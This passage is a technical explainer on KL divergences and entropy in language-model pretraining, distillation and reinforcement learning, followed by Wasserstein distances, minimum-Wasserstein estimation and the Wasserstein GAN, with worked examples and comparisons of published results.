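The rule holds on average across contexts but can fail in a single one. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common contexts. In the first, the next word is "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. In the second, each has probability 0.5. The best forward-KL fit gives "yes" probability 0.7 in both contexts, so its entropy is 0.61 nats. The source entropies are 0.33 and 0.69 nats, with an average of 0.51. The remaining KL averages 0.10 nats. The model is less certain than the source on average, but more certain in the second context. Zucchet and Linderman show that the rule holds in every context if the model can rescale its logits separately in each.

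Developers usually stop pretraining before the loss stops falling, so the identity need not hold for real models. Zucchet and Linderman tested it on four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public, and on eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Averaged over about two million tokens per checkpoint, entropy closely matched cross-entropy in both families. Larger models have a lower loss, so they also have a lower entropy. After supervised fine-tuning, the OLMo models' entropy and cross-entropy matched on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data, as the theory predicts, since the identity applies to the data on which the model last reached a stationary point.

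Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models leak probability outside the support of the data, rather than being overconfident about likely tokens. The identity does not establish this leakage. In the yes-or-no example, the model's extra entropy comes from giving "no" a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1, and "no" does occur in the data. A model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall word frequencies also satisfies the identity. The match is good evidence that pretrained models are too spread out on average, but it doesn't show where the excess probability is.

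### Two separate choices in distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher, usually a larger model. Most current work on distilling language models starts from two 2023 methods. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimises reverse KL on text generated by the student. Generalised knowledge distillation, by Agarwal and colleagues, trains on a mix of student and teacher text and allows divergences that interpolate between forward and reverse KL. Training on the student's text is called on-policy, and training on the teacher's text is called off-policy. On-policy training includes the contexts that the student's own mistakes create.

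*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods usually tie the source of the text to the divergence. By the chain rule, forward KL over whole answers is a sum of next-token forward KLs in contexts that the teacher wrote. Reverse KL over whole answers is a sum of next-token reverse KLs in contexts that the student wrote. But once the teacher supplies its full next-token distribution, a developer can compute either KL in contexts from either model, which gives four combinations.

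Zucchet and Linderman tried all four combinations of forward or reverse KL with on-policy or off-policy text. Their student was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, and the teachers were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training data were mathematics problems. Across all twelve runs, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. On-policy text gave a higher entropy than off-policy text, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. On-policy distillation has a reputation for making models less varied, but in these runs the lower entropy came from the reverse KL that developers normally pair with it.

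Each run used a single seed, but the pattern was the same for every teacher, so a chance result is unlikely. The runs do not test the entropy identity, because Zucchet and Linderman trained in a 16-bit format whose rounding erased every update to the network's normalisation gains, including the one that sets the scale of the logits.

### When reverse KL raises entropy

Reverse KL has no equivalent of the entropy identity, and the sign of its effect depends on the task. For example, suppose again that a model must give the same distribution for two equally common contexts. The best forward-KL fit is the average of the teacher's two distributions, and the best reverse-KL fit is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1.

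| Teacher in the two contexts | Teacher entropy | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.01, 0.49) | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first row, reverse KL concentrates on the token that is likely in both contexts, so entropy falls. In the second row, no token is likely in both contexts, and reverse KL spreads its probability just as forward KL does.

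Zucchet and Linderman found the same change of sign in a toy language model. It assigns each context a random vector of 128 numbers, which a single linear layer with a softmax turns into probabilities for 64 tokens. All contexts share the layer's weights, so the model can fit only a limited number of them. With few contexts, minimizing either KL reproduces the teacher's distributions and their entropy. With more contexts, reverse KL makes the model's entropy lower than the teacher's, but past a certain number the entropy suddenly becomes higher. The same happens as the teacher's distributions become flatter. In the language-model runs, reverse KL never raised the average entropy, so the inflation may matter only for particular hard contexts.

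### Self-distillation

A developer without a stronger model can use a copy of the student as the teacher and give that copy extra information, such as a successful answer to the same question. The extra information makes the teacher more certain than the student.

Zucchet and Linderman fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct this way on multiple-choice chemistry questions, and the model's entropy collapsed under reverse KL. The student became more certain than its teacher, and because the next teacher started from that student, the loss of entropy compounded. A divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL avoided the collapse when the teacher was a slow-moving average of earlier students, but not when the teacher was the current student.

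The chemistry runs used one seed each. Repeating the experiment with Qwen3-0.6B on school-level word problems, mostly with three seeds, gave the same ordering. As long as entropy did not collapse, the choice of divergence and teacher changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. Zucchet and Linderman found that the self-distillation paper by Shenfeld and colleagues reports reverse KL, while its code uses forward KL.

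### What accuracy gained or lost

Lower entropy can help or hurt accuracy. The base student in the twelve distillation runs solved 42.87 per cent of the 500 competition problems in MATH500. All twelve distilled students scored between 43.00 and 46.27 per cent at a sampling temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the next-token probabilities. At a temperature of 1, forward KL left the student worse than the base model, while reverse KL slightly improved it. A student with higher entropy is more likely to sample a wrong token somewhere in a long solution, so part of the apparent loss of accuracy from forward KL comes from the sampling temperature. Zucchet and Linderman did not tune for accuracy and advise against ranking the methods from these runs.

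Studies that did compare accuracy disagree about which direction is better.

| Study | Student and task | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B-Base, MATH500, short on-policy training | 34.3% | 42.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, MATH500, on-policy | 67.2% | 67.8% |
| Piskorz and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, three reasoning tasks | 71–73% | 35–72% |
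| *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, recent news | 38.0% | 11.0% |
| *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tool use | 66.3% | 55.7% |

Zhao and colleagues found that reverse KL raised mean accuracy by 2.45 points across their comparisons, averaged over three runs. It did not reliably raise the share of problems the student solved at least once in several attempts, and it fell behind forward KL on that measure when answers could be up to 4,096 tokens long. At that length, reverse KL also drove entropy close to zero and often pushed answers towards the limit. Giving forward KL a large weight in a mixture of the two prevented this with little or no loss of accuracy.

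Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, 2026) found that forward KL gave nearly the same accuracy at both learning rates they tried and on either kind of text. Reverse KL's accuracy ranged from nearly equal to forward KL's to less than half of it. The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues, because Piskorz and colleagues used rates 20 and 100 times higher. In Zucchet and Linderman's self-distillation runs on word problems, reverse KL ended below the base model at the lower of Piskorz and colleagues' two rates, while divergences nearer to forward KL still improved on the base model at three times that rate. Piskorz and colleagues also trained a separate teacher for each task, so the learning rate is not the only difference between the studies.

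The source of the text mattered less for accuracy in their experiments. The best average accuracy was 72 per cent with on-policy text and 73 per cent with off-policy text. However, on-policy text did help student models on harder versions of an arithmetic task, under both KLs.

A more specific explanation for the news result is that *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested facts the model did not know before training. The student at first gives the right name almost no probability, so reverse KL provides almost no gradient to raise that probability, as with a dropped peak. On tool use, where the model already scored 34 per cent, the gap between the two KLs was much smaller.

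*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, recommends an order of training that fits this result. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, because forward KL adds tokens that the student would not otherwise produce, and reverse KL then sharpens the student's distribution over the tokens it now produces. On-policy distillation with reverse KL raised a Qwen3 student's score on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, from 60 to 70 per cent in about 150 steps. Thinking Machines estimates that supervised fine-tuning would need 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score. The post does not test on-policy distillation with forward KL, so its results support on-policy distillation but not the choice of reverse KL over forward KL.

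Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that 18.5 per cent of tokens in answers from an 8-billion-parameter teacher had an entropy of at least 1 nat, compared with 6.8 per cent for the student after ordinary on-policy distillation. Their method uses reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, the mean accuracy of the three students rose by 1.2, 1.0 and 1.8 points. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points. A simple entropy bonus kept entropy at about the same level but gave 66.9 per cent on MATH500, against 68.7 for the combined method. The gain therefore seems to come from spreading probability over tokens that are plausible under the teacher, rather than from raising entropy in general.

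Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, take the opposite approach to entropy. They concentrate on tokens where the student is unsure and the teacher is confident, and add a term that lowers the student's entropy on selected tokens. They also report large gains on reasoning benchmarks. The two results are compatible if the gains depend on matching the teacher's certainty at each token rather than on the average level of entropy.

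### KL penalties in reinforcement learning

After distillation, or instead of it, developers often use reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's answers that earn a reward. A model with low entropy can be a bad starting point for this. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a student distilled with reverse KL began reinforcement learning at about 45 per cent on MATH500 and fell to about 36, while one distilled with forward KL began at about 40 and rose to about 45. *OPD Before RL* (2026) also chose forward KL for distillation, after it gave higher entropy at every checkpoint and better scores at most of them. But the two implementations estimated their KLs differently, so the direction of the KL may not explain the whole difference.

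Reinforcement learning can have its own KL term, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. With a reward r and a reverse-KL penalty of strength β, the developer maximises

average reward − β × KL(model‖reference)

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, give the optimal model, which assigns each answer a probability proportional to reference × e^(r/β). Substituting this back shows that the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL from the model being trained to that optimum. Reinforcement learning with this penalty therefore minimises reverse KL to a target that the reward defines. Any answer with probability zero under the reference also has probability zero under the target.

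A forward-KL penalty, KL(reference‖model), has a different optimum from the reverse-KL penalty. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.1, wrong answers keep a total probability of 0.02 per cent under the reverse penalty and 7.8 per cent under the forward penalty. The forward penalty leaves more because it becomes very large if the model stops giving answers that the reference gives.

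Yao and colleagues compared the two directions of KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base using GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The centred versions subtract an average KL so that the penalty does not always push the same way.

| Benchmark | Reverse | Forward | Reverse, centred | Forward, centred |
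|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.2 | 22.3 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 10.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.2 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| MinervaMath | 48.0 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Reverse KL is ahead on most rows, and Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. But centring the penalty, which does not change its direction, lowers reverse KL's MATH500 score by more than 16 points and puts it behind forward KL. The advantage of reverse KL in this setting therefore depends on how the developer estimates the penalty.

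Results also depend on where the penalty enters the calculation. GRPO implementations usually penalise each token only for its own divergence from the reference. An early token also affects the contexts of all later ones, so the exact gradient for that token includes their divergence too. When Yao and colleagues added this future term for a 30-billion-parameter model, the share of MATH500 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 90.2 per cent with the usual penalty to 96.1 per cent. With no penalty it was 91.6 per cent. A 4-billion-parameter model gained slightly on MATH500 but dropped from 46.5 to 41.1 per cent on AIME 2024. Thinking Machines dropped the corresponding term from its distillation method after finding that it did not improve results. When Yao and colleagues instead subtracted the KL from the reward before GRPO compared the answers in a group, training collapsed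 for all three models they tried.

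## The Wasserstein distance and the fits it produces

Every f-divergence depends only on the ratio of two densities at each point, so it doesn't reflect how far apart the points are. If the data all equal 0, a model that always produces 0.01 and a model that always produces 1,000 have the same Jensen-Shannon divergence from the data, log 2. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is much smaller for the model at 0.01 than for the one at 1,000.

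### Transport plans

A transport plan specifies how much probability to carry from each place in one distribution to each place in another. It has to use up all of the first distribution and build exactly the second. Mathematically, it is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x on its own follows p and y on its own follows q. W1 is the smallest average distance that any plan can achieve, and W2 does the same with squared distances:

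W1(p, q) = smallest E‖x − y‖ over all plans

W2(p, q) = square root of the smallest E‖x − y‖² over all plans

Suppose the data are the points 0, 1 and 6, and the model produces 1, 3 and 5, all with probability one third.

| Plan | Distances moved | Average distance | Root of the average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1, 1→3, 6→5 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 0→3, 1→1, 6→5 | 3, 0, 1 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
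| 0→5, 1→3, 6→1 | 5, 2, 5 | 4.00 | 4.24 |

The plan in the top row is optimal for both distances, so W1 is 1.33 and W2 is 1.41. The plan in the middle row is also optimal for W1 but not for W2, because squaring makes one long move count for more than several short ones with the same total length.

The top row pairs the points in sorted order, which is always optimal on a line. W1 is then the area between the two cumulative distribution functions F and G, which give the probability of landing at or below each value:

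W1 = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

In the example, F and G differ by one third between 0 and 3 and again between 5 and 6, so the area is 4/3, as before. For W2, the formula uses the inverse functions, which give the value at each percentile:

W2² = ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u))² du

For two normals on a line, the squared W2 distance is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². The W2 distance between N(0, 1) and N(3, 1) is therefore 3, and it stays 3 if both standard deviations shrink to 0.01, while the KL divergence rises from 4.5 to 45,000 nats.

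### Parallel segments again

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, argued for W1 using the earlier example, where the data and model lie on parallel segments |θ| apart. Every transport plan must move all the probability a distance of at least |θ|, and moving each point straight across achieves this minimum, so W1 = |θ|.

| θ | W1 | Forward KL and reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
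|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 |

The slope of W1 is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative, so gradient descent moves θ toward zero from any starting point. But the slope does not shrink near zero, so with a fixed step size θ ends up jumping back and forth across it. Gradient descent on W2² = θ² avoids this because its slope, 2θ, shrinks as θ approaches zero.

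W1 is also informative when the supports cross. For the two segments that cross at a one-degree angle, W1 is 0.0087, about half the largest gap between them.

### Why W1 changes continuously

Suppose a generator turns a random input z into an output g_θ(z), and the output changes continuously with θ for every z. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that W1 between the data and the model is then continuous in θ. The proof feeds the same z to the generator at two settings, θ and θ′. The pairs (g_θ(z), g_θ′(z)) form a transport plan between the two model distributions, so

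W1(model at θ, model at θ′) ≤ E‖g_θ(Z) − g_θ′(Z)‖

As θ′ approaches θ, the distance between the two models' outputs shrinks to zero for every z. The average distance also shrinks to zero if the outputs lie in a bounded region, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. W1 obeys the triangle inequality, so the W1 distance from the data to the model cannot change by more than the W1 distance between the two models.

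The W1 distance can jump as θ changes if the model's outputs are not confined to a bounded region. For example, let z be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the output be zero except for a triangular spike of height 1/θ over the inputs between 0 and 2θ, with no spike when θ = 0. For each fixed z, the output tends to 0 as θ shrinks to 0, but the average output stays at 1. The W1 distance from this model to data that all equal 0 is therefore 1 for every small positive θ and 0 at θ = 0.

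If the generator's sensitivity to θ is also finite on average, W1 is differentiable for almost every θ. Ordinary feedforward networks with normal or uniform inputs meet this condition. The Jensen-Shannon divergence and both KLs have no such guarantee, as the table shows.

### What a weaker topology means

A measure of mismatch determines which sequences of models count as converging to the data. If every sequence that converges under one measure also converges under a second, but not the reverse, the second induces a weaker topology. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, on a bounded region, convergence in either direction of KL implies convergence in Jensen-Shannon and in total variation, which are equivalent. Convergence in total variation implies convergence in W1, because a transport plan only has to move the excess probability, and no move is longer than the region is wide.

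None of these implications can be reversed. The segment at θ = 1/n converges to the data in W1 as n grows, but its total variation from them stays at 1. Suppose instead that the data are uniform on [0, 1] and a model produces only the thousand values 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1, with equal probability. Moving each data point up to the nearest of these values shifts it by 0.0005 on average, so W1 is 0.0005, while total variation is again 1. Because W1 is weaker, it is easier to descend towards the data, but a small W1 also guarantees less, since this model never produces anything between its thousand values.

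The ordering can fail on an unbounded space. If the data all equal 0 and the model gives probability 1/n to the value n and the rest to 0, the forward KL falls to zero as n grows, but W1 stays at 1 and W2 equals √n. This happens because convergence in W1 also requires the average distance from a fixed point to converge, and W2 requires the same of the average squared distance, as Zhang and Chen point out in *Minimum Wasserstein Distance Estimator under Finite Location-scale Mixtures* (2021).

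On a fixed finite list of outcomes, such as a vocabulary of tokens, W1 converges exactly when total variation does, so its extra continuity matters for images and measurements but not for token probabilities.

### Fitting a model by Wasserstein distance

A sample of n observations is a distribution with probability 1/n on each one. Its KL divergence to a continuous model is infinite and its total variation from that model is 1, whatever the parameters θ, so neither can be minimised directly. The Wasserstein distance does change with θ, and the minimum Wasserstein estimate is the θ that minimises W1 or W2 between the model and the sample.

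*On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* proves that this estimate exists in large samples and converges, under three conditions:

- The sample converges to the data distribution in the chosen distance. For independent observations a finite mean is enough for W1, and a finite variance for W2. Many time series also qualify.
- A small change in θ makes a small change in the model, in the sense of convergence in distribution.
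- The parameter values that come close to the smallest possible distance form a bounded set.

The bounded-set condition fails, for example, when someone fits Student's t distributions with unlimited degrees of freedom to normal data, because the fit keeps improving as the degrees of freedom rise. None of the listed conditions involves densities or supports, and the true distribution need not belong to the family. If a single member of the family is closest to the true distribution, the estimate converges to it. This member serves as the pseudo-true parameter, but it generally differs from the one that minimises the forward KL.

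For a family defined by a location and a scale, the W2 estimate has a closed form, which Amari and Matsuda (2020) derive in *Wasserstein Statistics in One-dimensional Location-Scale Model*. If the standard member of the family has mean 0 and variance 1, the estimates are

μ̂ = the sample average

σ̂ = Σ kᵢ x₍ᵢ₎

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest observation. To get the weights kᵢ, cut the standard distribution into n slices of equal probability and take the mean of each slice, divided by n. For the observations −1, 0 and 1 and a normal family, the weights are −0.364, 0 and 0.364, so σ̂ is 0.73. Maximum likelihood gives 0.82.

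With W2, the location estimate is the sample average whatever the shape of the family. Maximum likelihood put the centre of a Laplace distribution fitted to gamma data at the median, 3.67, but W2 puts it at the mean, 4.

In large samples, the fitted standard deviation equals the true standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between the data's percentiles and the model's, so it is too small unless the two distributions have the same shape.

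### The interval family

W2 can choose among the uniform distributions on [θ, θ + 1] for the observations 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5, which maximum likelihood could not do. The best θ makes the model's mean, θ + 0.5, equal to the observations' mean, 0.867, so it is about 0.37. The fitted interval runs from 0.37 to 1.37 and misses 0.2 and 1.5 by small amounts. The W2 distance is 0.28 at this θ, 0.32 at θ = 0.2 and almost 1,000 at θ = 1,000. W1 gives a slightly different fit, θ = 0.4.

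When the data are uniform on [0, 1.2], the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for every θ from 0 to 0.2, but both Wasserstein distances have a single minimum at θ = 0.1, where the model leaves out an equal share of the data at each end.

This tolerance can make the estimate less precise when the family is correct. Amari and Matsuda show that, for a uniform model with unknown location and scale, the W2 estimate converges at the rate 1/√n, more slowly than maximum likelihood. With 1,000 uniform observations on [0, 1], the W2 estimate of θ has a standard error of 0.009, several times the width of the range of θ for which the fitted interval covers every observation. About nine times in ten, the fitted interval therefore excludes at least one observation, which makes the likelihood at that estimate zero. But for a correct normal model, the W2 estimate is as precise as maximum likelihood in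 large samples.

### The gap between the peaks

The Wasserstein distance does not improve the fit of a single normal to the two-peak target, where support is not the problem. The closest normal in W2 has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.97, and the closest in W1 has standard deviation 3.15, compared with 3.16 for maximum likelihood.

| Normal | Chosen by | Probability between −1 and 1 | W2 to the target |
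|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 3.16²) | maximum likelihood | 24.8% | 1.09 |
| N(0, 2.97²) | W2 | 26.3% | 1.07 |
| N(3, 1) | reverse KL, approximately | 2.3% | 3.75 |

The W2 fit puts slightly more probability between −1 and 1 than maximum likelihood, and its density at 0 is about 30 times the true density. A normal on the right-hand peak would leave the gap empty, but a transport plan would have to move half the data about six units. Mass in the middle is only about three units from either peak. The W2 fit always has the mean of the data, so it stays in the middle when the peaks move further apart, unlike the Jensen-Shannon and total variation fits.

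The Wasserstein distance helps when supports don't match, but it doesn't fix misspecification. It gives a finite, informative value where the likelihood is zero or infinite, but when the family can't represent the data, minimizing it still gives a compromise, as with any other objective.

The Wasserstein distance fixes the problem behind manifold overfitting. In the example with data at −1 and 1, a model with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.3 and 0.7 has half its probability two units from where it should be, so W1 is about 1 no matter how narrow the normals are. With the right weights and a standard deviation of 0.1, W1 is 0.08. Narrowing the peaks therefore no longer compensates for the wrong weights.

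Zhang and Chen studied a related failure of maximum likelihood in normal mixtures whose locations, widths and weights are all free. If one component is centred on a single observation and its width shrinks to zero, the likelihood grows without limit, so there is no maximum-likelihood estimate. The minimum Wasserstein estimate exists and converges to the truth, because a component that puts half the weight on one observation leaves a lot of probability to move to the others.

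But a small penalty on narrow components also makes the likelihood usable, and in Zhang and Chen's simulations, with 1,000 repetitions of each setting, it usually worked at least as well as the Wasserstein estimate. The two methods were nearly equal on two-component normal mixtures. The penalised likelihood was slightly closer to the truth on three-component normal mixtures and clearly closer on two-component logistic mixtures. When Zhang and Chen generated the components from Student's t distributions but fitted normals, the Wasserstein estimate was no more robust. With both methods, the fitted mixture often sorted observations into groups less accurately as the sample grew, because the fit was converging to the wrong model.

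The distance may still be easier to minimise than the negative log-likelihood. Kolouri, Rohde and Hoffmann (2017), in *Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Learning Gaussian Mixture Models*, drew samples from a mixture of two normals and plotted both objectives against the two means, with the widths and weights known. The negative log-likelihood had several local minima and the Wasserstein objective did not, although both were lowest at the same means. This advantage does not hold for mixtures in general. Zhang and Chen warn that their search can stop at a local minimum, and start it from several points.

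### Gamma and Cauchy data

*On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* also contains two experiments with misspecified models, each with 1,000 repetitions and up to 10,000 observations. Both use W1, approximated by simulating from the model.

The first experiment fits a normal to data from a gamma distribution with shape 10 and rate 5. Maximum likelihood and the W1 estimate both converge at the rate 1/√n, but to different values. Maximum likelihood approaches the mean and standard deviation of the data, 2 and 0.632. The closest normal in W1 has a mean of 1.964 and a standard deviation of 0.621, because it matches the lower and upper quartiles of a mildly skewed target. The difference in means is 0.036, smaller than the standard error of 0.063 with 100 observations. With 10,000 observations, it is about six times the standard error, and the distributions of the two estimates barely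 overlap.

The paper proves that the 1/√n rate also holds for misspecified models in one dimension if the distance rises at least linearly on each side of its minimum, as |θ| does. The gamma example does not meet this condition because its distance has a rounded minimum, but the estimate converges at the same rate in the experiment. In higher dimensions, the sample approaches the data distribution much more slowly, and the paper leaves the rate of the estimate open.

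The second experiment fits a normal to standard Cauchy data, for which the maximum-likelihood estimate never settles. The W1 estimates settle at 0 for the centre and about 2.15 to 2.2 for the standard deviation. The experiment also includes an estimator that minimises an approximate KL divergence computed from the distances between neighbouring sample points. Its estimate of the standard deviation settles near 1.65. The forward KL is infinite here, so this estimator cannot be approximating it. The normal that minimises the reverse KL has a standard deviation of about 1.63, close to this estimate.

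The convergence theorem doesn't cover the Cauchy case, because a Cauchy distribution has no finite mean and its W1 distance to every normal is infinite. The estimate still settles because the difference between two normals' distances to the data remains finite. Minimising W1 over centred normals selects the normal that agrees with the data at about the 12th and 88th percentiles, so extreme values do not enter the calculation. The 88th percentile is 2.54 for the Cauchy and 1.18 for N(0, 1), so the fitted standard deviation is their ratio, 2.15.

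The W2 estimate of the centre is the sample average, which does not converge for Cauchy data. The good result on Cauchy data therefore holds for W1 but not for Wasserstein distances in general.

### The choice of ground distance

Both W1 and W2 depend on a ground distance, the rule that gives the distance between two individual points. This is usually straight-line distance in the data's own units. The KL divergence needs no ground distance. Amari and Matsuda describe this as the basic difference between the two approaches, since reversible transformations of the data leave the KL divergence unchanged but alter transport costs.

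If every coordinate is rescaled by the same factor, the distance changes by that factor and the best fit stays the same. Rescaling only one coordinate can change which of two models is closer to the data. Suppose one model reproduces a population perfectly except that everyone is 0.1 metres too tall, and another except that everyone is 1 kilogram too heavy. With heights in metres and weights in kilograms, the W1 distances are 0.1 and 1, so the model with the wrong heights is closer. With heights in millimetres, the distances are 100 and 1, so the model with the wrong weights is closer.

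Taking logarithms of the data can change the W2 fit, even in one dimension. Suppose half the data equal 1 and half equal 100, and the model is the family of lognormal distributions whose logarithm has standard deviation 1. Maximum likelihood gives a median of 10, whether it uses the values or their logarithms. W2 gives a median of 10 on the logarithms but 18.8 on the values, where an error of ten units counts the same near 100 as near 1.

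In some applications this dependence is desirable. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) recommends the distance for measuring bias in a model's outputs because it responds to the size of a shift, as a measure of income inequality should. For images, however, straight-line distance between pixel values poorly reflects what people see. If a 28-by-28 picture of one-pixel black and white stripes is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes. The two pictures are 28 units apart, but a uniform grey square is only 14 from each. If the data contain the two striped pictures equally often and the model can produce only one image, W2 prefers the grey square to either picture.

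### KL and Wasserstein in experimental design

*Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration* (Yang, Dong and Wu, 2026) compares KL, W1 and W2 for choosing which measurement to take next. A good measurement here changes the researcher's beliefs a lot, and the divergence measures the change from the prior to the posterior.

The Wasserstein distance between a prior and a posterior depends on the posterior's location as well as its certainty. If the prior is uniform between −1 and 1, a posterior with all its probability on 0 is at a W2 distance of 0.58 from it. A posterior split equally between 0.4 and 0.8 is less certain, but its distance is 0.73 because much of the prior's probability has to move farther, from below 0. Yang and colleagues call this a false reward. A KL measure gives a posterior of a given shape the same value wherever it lies within the range of a uniform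 prior.

They then simulated a search for the source of a contaminant, with six measurements taken in sequence. When the researcher's model of the contaminant was correct, choosing measurements with KL usually worked better. Those chosen with the Wasserstein distances were closer to the edge of the search area, and it took about one more measurement to reach the same certainty. When the model assumed a source strength of 3 instead of the true 2, the Wasserstein distances worked better. The early measurements chosen with KL led to confident beliefs about the wrong location, and these beliefs didn't cover the true location until the fourth measurement, compared with the third for the Wasserstein distances. The gap was smaller when measurements were chosen using predicted results rather than actual ones.

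The advantage under a wrong model came partly from the same false reward, which led to less informative measurements. Those measurements left more probability near the truth and made the error easier to correct. Yang and colleagues do not conclude that Wasserstein distances are better in general. They also compare a prior with a posterior, rather than data with a fitted model, so their results are weak evidence about which objective to use for fitting.

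## Estimating and minimising the Wasserstein distance in training

W1 has a useful gradient where the f-divergences are flat or infinite, but a developer has to compute it to train on it. Its definition takes a minimum over all transport plans between the two distributions, and for images the developer has only samples from each.

### The dual form

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the distance travelled, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Take any such f and any transport plan, which pairs data points X with model points Y. Then

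E_data[f(X)] − E_model[f(Y)] = E[f(X) − f(Y)] ≤ E‖X − Y‖

The right-hand side is the cost of the plan. The inequality holds for the cheapest plan too, so the difference between the two averages of f never exceeds W1. The duality theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein adds that the best f closes the gap:

W1(p, q) = largest value of E_data[f] − E_model[f] over all 1-Lipschitz f

On a line, integration by parts shows why. If F and G are the cumulative distribution functions of the data and the model, the average of f under the data minus its average under the model equals ∫ f′(x)(G(x) − F(x)) dx. The slope f′ can be anything from −1 to 1, so the integral is largest when f′ is 1 where G is larger and −1 where F is larger. The integral is then the area between F and G, which is the earlier formula for W1.

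For the earlier example, with data points 0, 1 and 6 and model points 1, 3 and 5, the best f falls with slope −1 from 0 to 3 and rises with slope 1 from 5 to 6. No probability has to move between 3 and 5, so the slope there doesn't matter and we can set it to zero. With f(0) = 0, f averages −1 over the data and −2.33 over the model. The difference is 1.33, which matches the W1 we found before.

If we drop the slope limit and instead allow every function with values between 0 and 1, the largest difference in averages is the total variation, which is 1 for disjoint supports however far apart they are. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the choice of function class can radically change how such a measure behaves.

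### The Wasserstein GAN

In a Wasserstein GAN a neural network, the critic, stands in for f. Unlike the discriminator of the original GAN it outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 64 real images and generate 64 others. Adjust the critic to raise its average score on the real ones minus its average score on the generated ones.
2. Clip every critic weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01.
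3. Repeat until the critic has had five updates.
4. Generate 64 new images and adjust the generator to raise the critic's average score on them.

The fourth step relies on a theorem that gives the slope of W1 in the generator's parameters θ as −E[∇_θ f(g_θ(z))], where f is the best 1-Lipschitz function and g_θ(z) is the generated image. Changing θ also changes which f is best, but at a maximum a small change in f has no first-order effect, so the generator step can treat the critic as fixed. For the two parallel segments, with the data at 0 and the model at a positive θ, the best f is minus the horizontal coordinate. Its value on the model is −θ, so the formula gives a slope of 1, which is correct because W1 = θ here.

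Clipping keeps the critic's slope below some constant K that isn't known in advance, so the critic estimates K × W1 at best. If weights are clipped to [−0.01, 0.01] and units have slopes of at most 1, a layer connecting n units to n units can multiply a slope by up to 0.01n, which is 5.12 for 512 units and 0.64 for 64. Over ten layers, the limits are about 12 million and 0.01. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to impose the constraint. A wide clipping range makes the weights slow to reach their limits, and a narrow one can make gradients vanish in a deep network. They kept clipping because it was simple and worked well enough.

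*Wasserstein GAN* claims two benefits over the original GAN, based on experiments with 64 by 64 pixel photographs of bedrooms. First, its loss tracks the quality of the pictures. The critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance fell as the pictures improved and stayed flat when training failed, whereas the original GAN's estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence stayed near log 2 or rose even while its pictures improved. Second, its training is more stable. The Wasserstein GAN produced recognisable samples with all three generators tested: a standard convolutional network, the same network with fewer filters and no batch normalisation (which rescales activations inside the network), and a plain fully connected network. The original GAN failed with the second and produced very repetitive samples with the third.

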